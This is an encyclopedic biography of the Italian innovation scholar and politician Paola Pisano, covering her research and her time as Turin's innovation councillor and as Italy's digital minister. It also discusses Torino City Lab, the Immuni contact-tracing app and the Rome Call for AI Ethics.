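# Paola Pisano: from the University of Turin to Italy's innovation ministry and back

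## Education, consulting and research in Turin, 1999 to 2016

Paola Pisano, born in Turin in 1977, is an Italian scholar of innovation management, the study of how organisations develop new products and ways of working. She was Turin's councillor for innovation from 2016 to 2019 and then Italy's minister for technological innovation and digitalisation from 5 September 2019 to 13 February 2021. She has since returned to research at the University of Turin, where she works on AI systems that forecast conflict.

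### Councillors, a party and the academic ladder

"Councillor" here is a potentially misleading translation of *assessore*, a member of an Italian city's executive. Voters elect a mayor and a council, and the mayor then appoints the assessori, who each run a set of departments, much as ministers do in a national government. In a large city, assessori do not sit on the elected council and need not have stood for election. Chiara Appendino, who became mayor of Turin in June 2016, could therefore appoint Pisano, a university researcher who had never run for office. Pisano left blank every field about party posts, political activity and earlier public office in *Curriculum Vitae*, the form she signed for the city on 14 July 2016.

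Appendino belonged to the Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo and the internet entrepreneur Gianroberto Casaleggio founded in 2009. The party opposed the established parties and politics as a career, and it wanted citizens to take part in decisions online. It was later the largest party in both governments of prime minister Giuseppe Conte, and Pisano served in the second.

The lowest permanent rank at Italian universities is *ricercatore*, or researcher, a post that involves teaching as well as research. The ranks above it are associate professor and full professor. Under the older rules, a new researcher served three years on probation and then became a *ricercatore confermato*, or tenured researcher. A 2010 reform replaced new permanent researcher posts with fixed-term ones, but people already in permanent posts kept them. The University of Turin's rules on appointing professors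 cite a national law that still treats permanent researchers as a separate category (Università di Torino, 2020).

Promotion from researcher to associate professor takes two steps. A national committee first judges the candidate's publications and grants a qualification, the *abilitazione scientifica nazionale*. A university must then open a post and appoint the candidate to it, which may take years or never happen. The government has legislated to address this gap. The Ministero dell'università e della ricerca's *Piano straordinario per la progressione di carriera dei ricercatori a tempo indeterminato* (2024) is a special scheme for promoting permanent researchers who already hold the qualification.

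### Degrees and consulting

Almost everything on record about Pisano's life before politics comes from Pisano herself. At least five versions of her CV are public, and they disagree on several dates. The fullest for these years is *Paola Pisano*, a 22-page CV she signed in Turin in June 2021. It also has the most legal weight, because she declared its contents true under a law with criminal penalties for false statements.

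Pisano took her first degree, in economics and commerce, at the University of Turin in 1999, with a mark of 105 out of 110. In her thesis she assessed the teaching and financial strengths and weaknesses of distance education, and favoured using it for groups of more than 100 students. She completed a master's in business administration in 2002, with full marks and honours. For her master's thesis she worked with TOROC, the committee organising Turin's 2006 Winter Olympics, and studied whether the organisers of a large event could build a store of knowledge to hand on. Such committees disband after the event, and the next organisers start from nothing.

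Pisano describes the final project of her doctorate, which she finished in 2007, as an analysis of the first ten innovative organisations on the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue. From these she identified the main characteristics of an innovative company in each sector. The sample was small, and all ten firms were included because they were innovative. Without a comparison group, which she does not mention, such a study can describe successful innovators but cannot show whether the same traits were just as common in firms that failed to innovate.

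Pisano worked in business between and alongside her degrees. After a year as a clerk at Banca COMIT, a commercial bank, she worked at A&G, a Turin consulting firm, until 2005. The clients she names include the fashion house Versace (an industrial plan and an internal reorganisation), the tax collector Uniriscossione (reorganisation and staffing levels), Banca Mediocredito (new technology), and the publisher Paravia (digitising internal processes). She also worked on a new administrative system for CSI, the consortium that provides computing to the Piedmont region, the University of Turin and the city. CSI would later be one of her suppliers when she became the councillor responsible for the city's information systems.

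She then helped the French business school ESCP set up its Turin campus. The work covered an executive programme for managers, a tourism academy for Piedmont and a strategic analysis for a proposed hospital hub. Her June 2021 CV dates this work to 2005–2009, but *Curriculum Vitae Paola Pisano*, a two-page version that the Italian news site Key4biz published in September 2019, gives 2007–2010.

Her last assignment of this kind was in London in 2011 and 2012, with a consultancy called 3H Partner, for the drug company Pfizer. Pisano describes it best in *Professor Paola Pisano*, a CV that the Italian Olympic Committee's sports-law journal put online in December 2025. She writes that the project concerned Pfizer's animal-care business and that her team was to introduce a system for evaluating the performance of veterinary clinics and the professional development of the vets. None of the CVs gives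 results for any of the consulting work, and there are no accounts from the clients, so the entries show what Pisano was hired to do but little about how well it went.

### Researcher or professor?

Pisano joined the University of Turin's computer science department in 2006 as a researcher in the economics and management of firms, a year before finishing her doctorate. In *Paola Pisano*, the CV she gave the foreign ministry in July 2021, she gives the year she joined as 2007. She taught trainee programmers company management and the management of internet firms, and later a doctoral course on disruptive innovation. She also worked near people who built simulations, which mattered for her research.

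Her rank has caused some confusion. When she became minister, the news site Blitz Quotidiano introduced her as a *docente* of innovation management at the university. Pisano had used the same word for her profession on the city's form in 2016. In Italian, it means a teacher of any rank, but it is easily translated into English as "professor". *Paola Pisano*, an undated profile from the Network Science Institute at Northeastern University in Boston, calls her a professor without specifying a rank.

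Pisano's signed CV of June 2021 is more precise. It lists her as a tenured researcher from 2010 "to today" and as holding the national qualification for associate professor from 2017. She was therefore a tenured researcher throughout her time as councillor and minister, and for most of that time she was qualified for promotion to associate professor but had not been promoted.

By December 2025 Pisano was an associate professor in the department of economics and statistics. Her CV from that month dates the position "2006-to present", which, taken literally, contradicts her earlier CV on both rank and department. She probably attached her current title to the year she was hired, which would place the promotion between June 2021 and December 2025. No public document seems to give the year.

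Marco Pironti, Pisano's most frequent co-author, worked in the same department and field. He too became Turin's councillor for innovation, serving from 2019 to 2021, but at a later stage in his academic career. His CV, *Marco Pironti*, lists five years as a researcher, fourteen as an associate professor and a full professorship from 2019. Pisano had been a researcher for ten years when she became councillor.

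### Simulating how innovation spreads

Much of Pisano's early research concerns what happens when something new arrives among firms that deal with one another. From 2009 to 2011 she was part of a nationally funded project on the spread of innovation in complex social systems. She mainly used agent-based models.

An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates many separate decision-makers, called agents. The modeller gives each agent a starting position and rules for responding to the agents around it, then runs the program and observes how the whole population behaves. The method suits the study of how innovation spreads because one firm's decision often depends on its partners' decisions. For example, a supplier may adopt a new standard only once two of its customers have. Averages hide these dependencies, and whether an innovation spreads can depend on which firms are connected.

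Pironti, Marco Remondino and Pisano presented their model, E³, at a conference on electronic business in Milan in July 2009. Its agents form a network of enterprises and exchange competences, the things a firm knows how to do. They were interested in the effect of process innovation, meaning a new way of making or doing something rather than a new product. Two more papers on simulated enterprise networks followed that autumn, and in 2010 the same three published an article on clusters of firms that form after a radical innovation.

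They also wrote about the danger that a partner in an exchange of know-how may learn what it wants and leave. A 2011 chapter covers relational risk, a firm's fear of being let down by an ally, and how the perception of that risk affects alliances in turbulent periods. Pisano and Pironti returned to the subject in 2012 with a chapter on collaboration, opportunism and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose.

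Pisano's CVs list all this work by title and venue, without results. A well-known limit of simulation is that it only works out what follows from its rules. If real firms guard their knowledge more closely than simulated ones, the simulated pattern may never occur in practice. Pisano responded by bringing in evidence from real companies. In a 2010 paper on collaboration among firms, she proposed a method that combines case studies with a simulation model, and an earlier paper with Remondino moves from theory to cases to simulation. Case studies help to make the rules plausible, but testing whether the model predicts anything requires data on firms that were not used to build it.

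With two other colleagues, Marco Gribaudo and Daniele Manini, Pisano and Pironti tried a different approach, mean field analysis. Here the researcher stops following individual agents and tracks only the share of them in each state. In the simplest textbook case, if *x* is the share of firms that have adopted an innovation and *β* is the rate at which contact with an adopter wins over a firm that has not, then

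d*x*/d*t* = *βx*(1 − *x*).

Adoption starts slowly because there are few adopters to copy, speeds up, and then slows again as fewer firms are left to persuade. Solving the equation is far quicker than simulating thousands of agents, but its basic form treats every firm as equally likely to meet every other. This leaves out the network, which is a serious omission for this subject. The four applied the approach to the spread of "open" forms of organisation and, in the years after the financial crisis, to the regulation of financial markets.

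### 3D printing and the business model

From about 2012, Pisano's research shifted from networks of firms in general to particular technologies, especially 3D printing. A stay in London seems to have contributed to this shift. In 2011 and 2012 she was a visiting lecturer at the University of Westminster, where she led an MBA module on innovation and change. She then taught on a fashion marketing course at Glasgow Caledonian University's London campus. She began to publish with Alison Rieple, a professor of strategy at Westminster, and their work included a study of how British fashion designers in very small firms regard their location, peers and market.

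A business model is how a firm creates something of value, gets it to customers and is paid for it. 3D printing can disrupt all three. Because the machine builds an object in layers from a digital file, there is no mould to pay for, and a run of ten need not cost much more per piece than a run of ten thousand. A designer who once had to sell a drawing to a manufacturer can sell the finished object, or sell the file and let the customer print it.

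A 2012 conference paper in Boston by Pisano and her co-authors covered design from concept to a product ready for sale. Her 2014 article with Cabirio Cautela and Pironti analysed 3D-printing design enterprises and the networked business models emerging among them, and a 2016 book chapter discussed the designer's changing role. A related paper, which won an award at the 2013 conference of the Italian management journal *Sinergie*, proposed an "open long tail" model. The "long tail" is the large number of products that each sell in small quantities but together make up a sizeable market.

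These papers study a few design firms at an early moment. Such research is useful for showing that a new arrangement exists and how its parts fit together, but much less useful for predicting how common it will become or whether it will stay profitable. In the early 2010s nobody had the data to settle those questions.

In July 2016, Pisano claimed on the city's form to have 70 international publications. The numbered list in her June 2021 CV has 72 entries, 61 of them from 2016 or earlier. Those 61 include Italian textbooks and some papers that appear twice, as a conference paper and as an article. Either the later list is incomplete or the earlier figure was too high.

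### ICxT

In 2014 Pisano became the first director of ICxT, the university's interdepartmental innovation centre. Its job was technology transfer, or moving knowledge from the university to companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, which in Piedmont rarely have their own research departments.

Ten departments joined the centre: computer science, chemistry, life sciences, law, psychology, philosophy and education, political and social studies, management, and two in economics. Pisano describes eight laboratories, each with its own subject, that shared two more for prototyping, testing and exchanging skills. The centre worked on automated manufacturing, smart cities, and energy and the environment. In principle, a company could bring in an idea and get help at every stage, from studying materials through prototyping and testing to industrial production.

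Pisano also ran one of the eight, the Smart Factory Lab. The two firms she singles out from it are Carioca, which makes felt-tip pens, and Caffè Alberto, a coffee company. In 2015 the university and a software house worked on repositioning Caffè Alberto's brand, which was more marketing than manufacturing. Telecom Italia, a much larger partner, paid for three research contracts the same year, one of them an analysis of the smart factory and the businesses around it.

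There is little outside evidence about ICxT. Pironti, who directed the centre from 2017 to 2020, describes it in almost the same words as Pisano, so one of them probably copied the other or both copied the centre's own text. His dates are consistent with hers, since she gives 2016 as the end of her term. Her most recent CV credits ICxT with more than 40 researchers and professors and over 50 corporate partners, but these are totals "to date" and include any added after she left. She does not say how many firms the centre served in her two years, or how many products reached the market as a result.

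## Turin's councillor for innovation, 2016 to 2019

Pisano joined Appendino's executive in the summer of 2016, within weeks of the election. No public account seems to explain why Appendino chose her. The most likely reason is her work with local firms at ICxT, because Appendino had similar plans for the city. Appendino later argued on Beppe Grillo's blog that tourism alone could not make up for the industry Turin had lost, and that the city had to start again from manufacturing and technology. She named Torino City Lab as one of the policies meant to achieve this and credited it to Pisano.

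### A wide brief

The form Pisano signed in July 2016 lists her five responsibilities: innovation, the smart city project, the city's information systems, civic services and street names. "Smart city" is a loose term for using sensors, data and networks to run urban services. Civic services included the *anagrafe*, the registry that nearly everyone in Turin needed for certificates, identity cards or changes of address.

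Pisano's post was new in that it combined tasks previously split between two councillors and put innovation first. Under the previous mayor, Piero Fassino, Enzo La Volta was responsible for innovation policy along with the environment, public works and parks, according to Blitz Quotidiano's list of the executive's members. Stefano Gallo had civic services and information systems. Pisano was therefore not quite right when she told the news agency AGI in January 2019 that Turin had never had a councillor for innovation. In the same interview, which Blitz Quotidiano republished, she said she had run the new department rather like a start-up.

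Pisano also kept up her university work. According to her signed CV, she led several research projects on automated factories in 2017 and 2018, and sat on the boards of the Politecnico's start-up incubator, I3P, and the technology cluster Torino Wireless until 2019. An OECD biography describes her as the city's representative at both.

### How Torino City Lab works

In late 2016 Pisano went to California to meet the team behind Startup in Residence, San Francisco's scheme for pairing start-ups with city departments (Città di Torino, *November 28th-December 3rd 2016 Mission to the USA*). Turin had already begun something similar on a small scale. Torino City Lab traces its history to 29 tests in a single district, Campidoglio, in 2016. In 2018 the city funded projects by eight companies in its suburbs. Torino City Lab opened that October and offered the whole city for testing.

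A company applies with a product it has not yet brought to market. Pisano wanted high-risk "frontier" innovations. The company proposes a test that addresses a "challenge", meaning a need the city has identified, and must offer something of public interest. If the city accepts, the two sign a trial contract.

Torino City Lab's undated slides, *An "open laboratory"*, list four things the city then provides. The company may use streets, parks and other public property, and it can draw on the city's staff, procedures, services and data. It also gets a single contact point inside the administration and introductions to more than 90 partner organisations. Without the single contact point, a firm that wants to fly a drone over a park might have to negotiate with several offices, each of which could stop the project. The city also promises simpler conditions for testing, but it can simplify only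 its own procedures. National law governs airspace and road vehicles, and Pisano took up that problem as minister with Sperimentazione Italia.

Pisano's example of a finished trial was a robot bar. It mixed and served cocktails to the public for three months, and the company used people's comments to improve the machine. By her account, the company then hired a few people in Turin and began selling the improved robot. The trial gave the city no new public service, but it fitted her aim. She called City Lab an economic policy and told AGI that Turin wanted to be the partner of companies that needed a place to test, not to buy technology to solve its problems. However, a council text, Città di Torino (2016), had asked the mayor and executive to build the smart city from people and their relationships rather than from technology.

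In *Sustainable IT for (Sustainable) Cities* (2021), Nicola Farronato, the head of the city's innovation team, described a company's path as testing, adoption and scaling. The city does not have to buy what a company has tested, and public bodies in Italy normally have to hold a tender for a large purchase.

Futura Magazine (2019), the student paper of the University of Turin's journalism master's programme, found that another obstacle was the limited hours of the City Lab desk at the town hall, which opened one day a week.

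### Drones in the centre and in Parco Dora

Turin celebrates its patron saint, St John, on 24 June, traditionally with fireworks. In 2018 the city replaced them with 200 illuminated drones over Piazza Castello. Futura Magazine recalled that people reacted with surprise, some appreciation and ironic comments, and nicknamed Pisano "the lady of the drones". A second show followed in 2019.

In the AGI interview, Pisano defended the first show as a way to advertise that Turin was ready to test drones. She said that a partnership with the chip maker Intel had followed, that the Chinese drone maker DJI was coming to run a trial, and that the aerospace company Leonardo had proposed a large project that it could not yet reveal. However, a light show has little value as a test of the technology, because the drones fly paths planned in advance, in airspace closed to everyone else. A drone that inspects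 a bridge or carries a parcel has to cope with whatever it meets.

DoraLab, which Appendino and Pisano opened in Parco Dora, a park on former industrial land, was for the harder drone work. Appendino set out two main uses, inspecting infrastructure and helping the municipal police. For inspections, a technician would watch live high-definition images from a drone instead of putting up scaffolding, so checks would cost less and could take place more often. The police could film complicated road accidents from above and watch places that were dangerous or hard to reach. Appendino also wanted police drones to map heat loss from buildings, look for diseased trees, monitor riverbanks and watch over runners in parks at risky hours. She presented watching over runners purely as a safety measure and did not mention privacy.

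In November 2019, two months after Pisano left for Rome, the police drones were in a depot. Officers told Futura Magazine they had no authorisation to fly them, although the drones had carried loads of up to 100 kg in exercises. ENAC, Italy's civil aviation authority, had just announced intensive trials in Parco Dora and Parco Stura with the phone company TIM and the Politecnico. The city continued with drones and still counts DoraLab among its special test areas. Torino City Lab says a drone for carrying transplant organs made its debut on 1 October 2024, more than six years after the first light show.

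### The road circuit and the driverless bus

The vehicle trials began with an agreement signed in March, apparently in 2018. The signatories, whom Pisano listed in an article on beppegrillo.it, included Fiat Chrysler, General Motors' engineering company in Turin, the car designer Italdesign, TIM, the network company Open Fiber and both of the city's universities. They planned to test self-driving vehicles and "connected" ones, which exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment, and to adapt the road network to them.

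The result was a 35 km circuit on city streets. Farronato still gave the same length in 2021. Streets are a much better test than a private track because they have pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and badly parked vans, but they are also harder to get access to. In November 2019 Futura Magazine reported that, after many tests at Lingotto, the former Fiat factory, it was still difficult to get the driverless car onto the road.

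Only the preparation for Turin's autonomous bus took place while Pisano was councillor. She announced the first driverless buses in January 2020, when she was already minister. The vehicle was a small electric shuttle named Olli. The city does not seem to have published the most useful results, which would be how far the shuttle drove without help and how often a person had to take over. By late 2025 Turin had another driverless shuttle, AuToMove, which the city also calls experimental.

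### DecidiTorino and Torino Social Impact

Pisano was also responsible for citizen participation, and her main tool for it was a website called DecidiTorino. It ran on Consul, free software that Madrid's city government had developed for its own residents. Pisano presented the Turin version at a Consul conference in Madrid in November 2017. On a Consul site, registered residents post proposals and others add their support. Proposals that reach a set level of support go forward for a decision. Where money is involved, city staff usually check first that the idea is legal and estimate its cost, and residents then vote on how to divide a fixed sum.

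The number of supporters a proposal needs largely determines how much power such a site gives people. A threshold that is too high blocks every proposal, while a very low one lets a small organised group set the agenda. It is unclear how many supporters Turin required before a proposal could receive city funding, or how many proposals reached that threshold.

Torino Social Impact is a network for businesses and investors that want a social benefit as well as a return. It had more than 334 members when Turin became European Capital of Innovation for 2024–25, according to *Torino (Italy)*, the European Innovation Council's profile of the winner. The council, an EU body that supports new technology, names the network and City Lab as the city's two main innovation platforms. Pisano's contribution to the network is harder to establish than her contribution to City Lab.

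### What remained after the trials

In September 2021 Farronato counted more than 50 City Lab projects. The city's later slides give more than 60 trial contracts since 2018 and more than 35 ongoing projects. The ongoing projects may include trials that had only just started, so these figures don't show what share of trials lasted. The city gives no figure for how many trials became permanent services, the outcome that would matter most to residents.

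City Lab outlived Appendino's administration. In 2021, with money from the ministry of economic development, it produced a spin-off, CTE NEXT, a centre that helps small companies use 5G and other new technology. The European prize is further evidence that the programme stayed active, though the winner's profile mostly lists partners, laboratories and plans.

It is unclear whether City Lab helped Turin's economy. It was barely a year old in 2019, when Futura Magazine counted 364 officially registered innovative start-ups in Turin and 2,008 in Milan, so the gap is almost no evidence of its effect. Maurizio Campia, who had founded a pharmacy delivery company, complained to the magazine that events for start-ups often led to nothing and that Turin had no venture capital funds of its own. Pisano had already told AGI in January that she was trying to bring such funds into the City Lab model.

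Some of the academic literature on the programme comes from the people who ran it. In 2018, while still councillor, Pisano published an article on the "lean smart city" with Pironti and two other colleagues. She also co-wrote a 2020 conference paper on Torino City Lab as an "open innovation participatory ecosystem" with four others, including Farronato and Pironti, her successor as councillor. They knew details that an outsider would struggle to obtain, but they also had a stake in how the programme was judged, so their paper is better evidence of how it was meant to work than of whether it succeeded.

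### Interviews, an award and a refusal

Pisano's public case for new technology was mostly about inclusion. She told AGI that driverless cars could be shared and would help elderly people, disabled people and children get around. She said drones could send back pictures after a terrorist attack or serious accident, when it was too dangerous for people to go in. She also hoped to bring to Turin remotely operated robots that would let disabled people and long-term hospital patients take jobs otherwise closed to them, though she admitted the city was still a long way from this. On 5G, she thought attracting companies to offer services mattered more than the number of antennas.

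In September 2018 the magazine *Digitalic* ranked Pisano first in its list of the most influential women in digital technology in Italy, ahead of the make-up blogger Clio Zammatteo, the journalist Milena Gabanelli and the astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti. A ranking across such different careers measures prominence rather than results in office. Pisano called the award unexpected, then added that perhaps she and her team had deserved it.

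Her prominence also attracted Luigi Di Maio, who led the Five Star Movement and wanted her to head one of its lists for the European elections of May 2019. She refused because she wanted to stay in Turin and continue the projects she had started, but she left that September to become a minister.

### The registry

Pisano's critics focused on the basic services in her brief. Stefano Lo Russo, who has since become mayor, led the opposition Democratic Party group on the city council in 2019. When Pisano became minister that year, he credited her with opening the city to investment and trials but said she had been unable to run essential services. In remarks to *Il Foglio*, reported by Blitz Quotidiano, he called waits of more than four months for an identity card "mind-boggling". Futura Magazine wrote that the robot kiosks meant to shorten the queues had not helped.

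Silvio Magliano, an elected council member, made a more detailed complaint on 14 October 2019. His formal question to the mayor, *Lasciate ogni speranza, voi ch'intrate. Se riuscite a entrare* (2019), takes Dante's line about abandoning hope on entering hell and adds "if you manage to get in". Magliano reported waits of five to six months for the electronic identity card, too few staff and closed branch offices. Outside the central registry, which opened at 8:30, unknown people were handing out queue numbers from five in the morning. On 23 September someone gave out 50 in about an hour. A resident who urgently needed a certificate to choose a doctor could not get in.

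Pisano had left nearly three weeks before that morning, but waits of several months must have built up while she was in charge. Neither politician compared Turin with other Italian cities, which were also replacing paper cards with electronic ones, so their figures don't show how much of the delay was due to her management and how much to a national problem.

Magliano wrote that Pisano had often answered questions about the registry in council, but that her account had not matched residents' experience. The closest she came to a public reply was in the AGI interview, eight months before Lo Russo's attack. She said people told her she should have waited for a better moment for some projects, but the city could not wait. She planned registry services that would respond to voice commands, as Amazon's Alexa does. She was also about to present TorinoFacile, a portal modelled on online banking,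 where residents would find the data the city held on them. She accepted that some people would always be offline and needed an equally easy service, but none of this dealt with the shortage of staff at the counters.

When Pironti succeeded her, he took over innovation, the smart city project and information systems, and also became responsible for European funds. His CV does not list civic services among his responsibilities.

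## Minister for innovation, 2019 to 2021

Pisano moved to Rome after a change of coalition. In August 2019 the Five Star Movement's government with the League, a right-wing party, collapsed, and Conte formed a second one with the Democratic Party, which had been Pisano's opposition in Turin. The Presidente della Repubblica's *Nomina dei Ministri* (2019), a decree of 4 September, names her among the ministers without portfolio. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *DPCM 17 luglio 2020* (2020), Conte made her responsible for innovation and digitalisation the next day. On 26 September he added the supervision of AGID, the agency that sets technical rules for public bodies' computing. Pisano was not a member of parliament, according to the Camera dei deputati's *II Governo Conte*, an official list of the cabinet, and as in Turin she took office without having stood for election.

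### A minister without a ministry

Pisano was a minister without portfolio, with a seat and a vote in cabinet but no ministry of her own. She worked through the Department for Digital Transformation, which is part of the prime minister's office. A special commissioner had previously run the national digital agenda, and a decree, Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2019), covers the transfer of those powers to the prime minister or a delegated minister. The delegated minister could also appoint AGID's director general after an open selection, according to a document published by AGID. These were mostly powers to set standards and coordinate. The tax office, the courts and the health service kept their own systems and budgets, so Pisano chaired a committee of all the ministers and depended on their cooperation for much of what she planned.

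Pisano revived a ministerial post that had been vacant for eight years. Lucio Stanca, a former IBM executive, was minister for innovation and technology from 2001 to 2006, and two later ministers combined innovation with public administration until 2011. Her department also existed before she arrived, and the Department for Digital Transformation's *Structure* traces it to a decree of 19 June 2019. Pisano is therefore only partly right when she writes in her December 2025 CV that no Italian government had ever had a ministry of technological innovation and digitalisation and that she set it up from scratch. She did have to find staff for a very young department. By her own count she recruited more than 100 people and reached an equal balance of men and women.

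### The strategy, IO and digital identity

About three months after taking office, Pisano presented a national plan of 21 actions, the Department for Digital Transformation's *2025 Strategia per l'innovazione tecnologica e la digitalizzazione del Paese*. It is clearer about the problems than about how to fix them. Public bodies needed at least four and a half months to buy technology, the process favoured the lowest price over the best product, and three suppliers met 52% of the demand. Many of the remedies were new committees, funds or platforms, and the pandemic reached Italy before most of them had made much progress.

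IO, the plan's most visible product, is a phone app meant to bring together the services of thousands of public offices. Residents log in once, receive notices such as a reminder to renew a driving licence, and can pay fees and fines. A government digital team had started work on IO before Pisano's appointment, and five cities were testing it when she presented the strategy. It reached the public in spring 2020. That summer the government offered families a holiday voucher that they could claim only through IO, which gave people a strong reason to install it. However, a town still has to connect its services to the app, and IO could do little for people in Turin who were waiting for a clerk to issue an electronic identity card.

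To use IO, people need a digital identity, which can be the electronic identity card or SPID, a login that approved companies issue. In *Conferenza di Pontignano 2020* (2020), a speech to an annual British-Italian conference, Pisano said that digital identities had risen from about 4.5 million at the end of 2019 to about 11 million in October 2020. Lockdowns and online benefit claims probably explain much of this growth. Her own clearest contribution was a provision in the government's 2020 simplification decree, which made SPID and the identity card the only ways to log in to public services online from 28 February 2021. She did not achieve a more ambitious aim in the strategy, to have the state issue digital identities directly, as it does other identity documents.

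The same decree provided for a national cloud. Pisano told the conference that the public sector spent €5.8 billion a year on information technology, €2 billion of it on building and maintaining data centres. She wanted public bodies to close their own centres and share secure ones, which would be safer and cheaper. The shared infrastructure opened only after she left office.

### Sperimentazione Italia

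Sperimentazione Italia, which Pisano first called the "right to innovate", lets a firm whose product conflicts with an existing rule ask the state for temporary permission to test it. It was her response to the limits that national law had placed on Torino City Lab's trials. Under the strategy, the minister consults the other administrations concerned and judges whether the idea is new and feasible and how it would affect society and the market. She can then allow a trial for a limited time and under conditions, but some areas of law allow no exceptions.

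The 2020 decree turned this into a single simplified authorisation that replaces the usual permits. If the trial succeeds, the government must promote a change in the rules so that the activity can continue at full scale. This last step matters most to a company, because without it the company would have to stop when its authorisation expires, even after a successful trial. It is also the least certain step, because parliament has to pass any new law the government proposes. Pisano lists the scheme among her achievements in her CV but does not say how many trials it allowed or whether any rule changed as a result.

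### Immuni

Immuni, the government's app for warning people of contact with someone infected with Covid-19, was probably Pisano's best-known project, and it had very little effect on the epidemic. *Covid-19 e innovazione tecnologica* (2020), her evidence to the Chamber of Deputies on 30 April, describes how the government chose it. The government asked for proposals between 24 and 26 March. A working group of experts then picked Immuni and CovidApp as the best candidates for testing in parallel, and considered Immuni the more advanced. On 10 April Pisano and the health minister recommended Immuni to Conte. She did not mention any parallel test being carried out. The developer, Bending Spoons, gave the state a free and permanent licence, and two state-owned companies helped run the system.

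A phone with Immuni sent out random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes it received from phones nearby. The codes changed frequently and contained no name or location. When a user tested positive, a health worker could help them upload their codes, if they agreed. Every other phone regularly downloaded the codes of infected users and compared them with those it had stored. The app showed a warning if the phone had been close enough to an infected user's phone for long enough. The comparison took place on the phone, so the state did not need a central list of who had met whom.

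At first it was unclear whether the app would work this way. Domenico Arcuri, the emergency commissioner, said it would have to connect to the national health service, and il manifesto global asked whether the state would build an enormous database of people's relationships. On 30 April Pisano told deputies that Italy would use Apple and Google's model and that the app would never track users' locations. The companies had in any case barred authorities using their technology from collecting GPS data, as The World (2020) reported. A decree of the same date made Immuni voluntary, protected people who refused it and required its data to be deleted by the end of 2020.

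Privacy was therefore fairly well protected, but the app needed many more users. It can warn people about an encounter only if both of them have it. If a share *p* of the population uses the app and people meet at random, both will have it in *p*² of encounters. ANSA's *Immuni is the app to help contain virus* (2020) gave 60% as the share of people the government had to convince, which would have covered 36% of encounters. On 23 July Pisano told the Senate that 4.3 million people, or 12% of smartphone owners, had downloaded it. Even among smartphone owners, that covers only about 1.4% of encounters. The true figure may have been higher, because users often know other users, or lower, because some people download an app and then delete it.

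The app had started well, with more than 500,000 downloads on its first day, according to Fedaiisf, a federation of pharmaceutical representatives. But AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) found that in the first month only 46 people who had tested positive agreed to send an alert, and 23 people learned of a possible exposure. Pisano replied that "this shows that the app is useful". The alerts did show that the technology worked, but 23 warnings in a month could do little to slow an epidemic.

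Parliament's security committee had already asked what counted as a contact, whether people who received a warning could get a test at once, and whether the app carried geopolitical risks. Several regions, including Pisano's own Piedmont, opposed the launch because they thought the app was ineffective. On 5 August, when downloads had reached 4.6 million, Pisano blamed "false information" and said on television that Immuni had already stopped two outbreaks, according to the Sicilian news site Quotidiano di Ragusa. This claim is difficult to prove because prevented infections cannot be counted.

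By the end of 2021, ten months after she left office, Immuni had sent 143,956 notifications and identified 44,880 cases, less than 1% of those Italy recorded in the same period. The number of cases is a better measure of the app's success than the later rise in downloads, because people could also use the app to obtain the Covid certificate they needed for work and travel. Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, studied apps in ten EU countries, including Italy, and found that governments had typically not assessed how well they worked or how they affected society.

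Pisano, however, writes in her CV that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave Immuni its highest score. She almost certainly means the rating by MIT Technology Review (2020), a magazine that MIT owns. Its journalists checked whether each country's app was voluntary, limited the use of data, deleted data, collected only what it needed and was transparent. Immuni may well have met all five conditions, although the magazine's log of changes does not give a final score for Italy. The log does show that on 12 May, before the app was available, the journalists raised Italy's mark for deleting data on the basis of a policy document. A top score would therefore be good evidence that the government had designed the app with care for privacy, but no evidence that the app helped to contain the virus.

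### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

On 28 February 2020, a week after Italy discovered its first local outbreak of Covid-19, Pisano signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics for the Italian government. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that studies ethical questions in medicine and technology, had promoted the text. In the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020), the Academy's president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, described it as a document of shared commitments and "not an official text of the Academy".

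The organisers set out six principles in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), a press release they wrote on the day and later put online:

- **Transparency:** AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
- **Inclusion:** the needs of all human beings count, so that everyone can benefit.
- **Responsibility:** those who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
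- **Impartiality:** they must not create bias or act on it.
- **Reliability:** systems must work reliably.
- **Security and privacy:** systems must be secure and respect users' privacy.

Besides Pisano and Paglia, the press release lists three first signatories: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; and Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Sources disagree about whether David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, signed. The organisers, who were in the best position to know, write only that he took part in the ceremony, while Kahn (2020), in the Fortune article *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, counts him as a signatory.

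The Call is not binding, and it has no penalties and no body that checks whether signatories follow it. Kahn expected critics to find it vague and impractical, and its wording supports that criticism. The transparency principle does not specify whether a system's makers, its users or the people it affects must be able to understand it. Researchers also disagree about how to measure reliability. Paglia argued that companies that signed would still have to change how they develop and distribute products, but the Call leaves each company to decide whether the principles are a reason to change.

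### From principles to suppliers

At the signing, Pisano named a way to give the principles some force. According to Quotidiano di Ragusa, she said the government aimed to apply principles to companies that would work with the public administration, and to begin using AI inside it in an ethical, transparent and inclusive way that respected privacy. A government that buys software can write conditions into a tender without first passing a law for the whole economy. A company that rejects those conditions can sell elsewhere, though it would give up a large customer.

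Principles must be much more specific before a buyer can use them. An official cannot easily score two bids on "transparency", but can check whether each supplier has documented its data and can explain why its system rejected an application. Timing also matters. Paglia warned that bringing in ethics "when everything is already decided is almost useless", in remarks on the Rome Call's page about the conference. A purchasing rule comes late for a finished product, but it may influence the next one's design if suppliers know the conditions in advance.

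Pisano had planned something similar before the ceremony. Her strategy included an "AI Ethical LAB-EL", a play on "lab" and "label". An alliance of public and private bodies would write an ethical and legal statute for AI with minimum rules for products, and products that met them could receive a kind of certificate. She also wanted AI to handle administrative procedures, especially repetitive ones that leave officials little discretion, and to assist the courts. These uses made certification more important, because an error in a court or benefits office can deprive someone of their rights.

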